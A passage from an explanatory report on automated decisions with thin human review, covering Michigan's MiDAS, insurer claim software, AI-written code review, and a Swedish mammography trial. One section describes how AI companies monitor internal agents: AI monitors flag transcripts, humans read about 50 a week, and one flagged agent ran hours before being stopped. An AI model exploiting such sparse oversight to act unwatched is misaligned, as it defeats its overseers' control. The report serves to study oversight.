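The agency's director had moved to "special projects" in January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state bore the most visible cost. It set out to refund more than $20.8 million after the review and agreed to a separate $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement excluded anyone whose money the state first collected before 9 March 2015, because of an earlier ruling on time limits reported by Legal News. Michigan now forbids findings of fraud based solely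 on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### A 1% target and a 1.2-second review

Two American health insurers kept their human reviewers but, according to news reports, gave them very little room or time to disagree with software.

In 2023, the news site STAT reported on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need nursing-home or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for patients in Medicare Advantage plans. Case managers followed each patient's progress, but their employer reportedly told them to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

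For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager could not add a day without missing it. If it applied to the average across her patients, she could give one patient an extra day only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, she would have a strong reason to agree with the prediction, even if she had full access to the records.

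UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Patients' families sued the company in November 2023. They say the company reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, though few patients appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had stated that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions.

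ProPublica reported in 2023 that a Cigna program checked whether a test or treatment matched the patient's diagnosis, and that company doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors reportedly rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The benefits official, at forty seconds per file, would need more than 3,300 hours to review the same number of claims.

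Cigna said that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients may still be billed for that treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the program to go ahead. That case also depends partly on a promise of human judgment, because plan documents said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary.

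Both rulings only allowed the claims to proceed. Neither shows how many denials were wrong, or whether slower reviewers would have made fewer mistakes.

### Three times as much code

Review can also become thinner because there is more to review. Software companies provide good evidence of this, although they are reviewing changes to programs rather than decisions about people. An engineer proposes a change in a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads and approves before the change becomes part of the main code.

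*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

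| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that got no human review grew much more. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 39 got a written comment and 11 got no human review. For every 100 earlier pull requests there were later 310, of which an estimated 65 got a comment and 99 got no human review.

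The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure doesn't capture undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, engineers may also miss changes that ought to be reversed. The company measured its success by merged pull requests per engineer, which would not fall if reviewers stopped reading the code.

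The data came from the company's own records, including its labels showing which changes AI had written. The researchers, none of whom work there, did the analysis. They regard the company as unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may get smaller gains in output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in public AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a human review throughout the study period. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The review rate fell most clearly among "fleet operators", the group with the most evidence of automation, from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Because their rate was already low before AI agents arrived, AI can explain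 only part of the difference between them and everyone else.

### Fifty transcripts a week

AI companies use agents for much of their own research, and other AI systems monitor those agents for harmful behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff review less than 0.01% of this activity. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and wants governments to require more disclosure.

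Anthropic reports that monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those. This implies a total of 50–100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every 1–2 million transcripts and one in every 2,000 flagged ones. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' runs reached a human reviewer.

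Apollo calculated these figures from what the companies chose to publish. The percentages cover safety monitoring, so they leave out engineers who read an agent's code as part of their ordinary work. If the monitors reliably picked out the dangerous transcripts, reading only 50 might be enough, even if that is a small share of the total.

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can tell how well their whole review process works. Apollo has planted faults in agents' work to test automated monitors at both companies, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read the flagged cases. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

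The speed of review also matters, because an agent usually keeps working until somebody stops it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers working through 50 a week would take almost two years, though a company could presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

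Both companies can be held to what they publish, but they choose what to measure and when to report it. Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard, with independent checks and regular tests that use planted faults to assess both the monitors and the staff.

### One radiologist instead of two

Sweden's breast-screening programme tested reduced human review before adopting it widely. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1–9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

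*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to the new arrangement or the old one. An important measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings in women whose last scan had seemed clear. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. The figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) and the trial's summary.

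| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44.2% and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The interval cancers help check this, because they include cancers that became apparent without screening.

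There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The trial was designed to test whether the new arrangement was not much worse than the old one, and the result fell within the margin the researchers had set. It did not establish that interval cancers became rarer, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Some headlines still called the difference a 12% reduction.

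The researchers also checked for harm during the trial, so they would have known before it ended if detection had fallen sharply. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

In the MASAI trial, most scans had one human reader instead of two, and that reader had help from AI. The trial is often cited as evidence that AI can replace a human reader, but it didn't test the two changes separately. A clinic that dropped the second reader without providing the same AI support could therefore get worse results.

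At least one radiologist still read every scan, and radiologists decided which women to call back, so a woman whose cancer they missed could ask a particular clinic and doctor for an explanation. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to removing people from the reading. In that trial, one radiologist with AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more, and AI alone also met the trial's standard for detection.

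### Four features compared

The cases differ in what the organisation tested, how it looked for errors, whether people could challenge a result, and who had to answer for it.

| Case | Testing beforehand | Error monitoring | Appeal | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Pilots that did not stop an unlawful method | Continued for three years after heavy criticism | Successful appeals left the method in place | The government, after litigation |
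| MiDAS | No reported test of accuracy | Large review after federal pressure | Existed, but many people learned of it too late | The state, through refunds and a settlement |
| nH Predict | No published test of the targets | No public sample of denials | Available, seldom used | UnitedHealth, in a continuing dispute |
| Cigna | No published test of the 1.2-second review | No public sample of denials | Available after the refusal to pay | Cigna, in a continuing dispute |
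| Software company | No reported trial of thinner review | Reversed changes, an incomplete measure | Engineers can reverse a change | The company |
| AI companies | Tests of monitors, none published of human reviewers | AI monitors with known gaps | No general route for outsiders | The companies, mostly through voluntary reports |
| MASAI | Randomised trial | Interim safety check and interval cancers | No formal appeal as part of the trial | The screening programme and its radiologists |

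MASAI did best on testing and monitoring, although it had no special appeal process. A woman whose cancer was missed can't appeal a result she believes is correct, so the researchers had to look for mistakes nobody had complained about. In Australia and Michigan, officials learned the size of the problem mainly through complaints, lawsuits and outside pressure. Drivers' complaints also led to the fine on Uber.

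Everyone knew which agency ran MiDAS, but that did not stop the system from making unsupported accusations for almost two years. The agency could have to pay for errors later, but that did not give its staff a reliable way to find them at the time.

Seven cases can't show which feature matters most. Medical researchers had to justify their trial in advance, while journalists and courts usually examine a welfare system after something has gone wrong. A royal commission would be unlikely to investigate an agency that quietly removed its reviewers and made fewer mistakes. The tasks also differ greatly. A radiologist can find a tumour on a scan, but a reviewer can't tell from a wage record whether someone intended to commit fraud.

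Michigan could have checked MiDAS's accusations at very little cost in the system's first month. Before the agency demanded any money, staff could have phoned 100 of the people whom MiDAS had accused because they had not replied, as well as their employers. If the rate of unsupported findings was anywhere near 85%, even the first 20 calls would almost certainly have exposed the problem.
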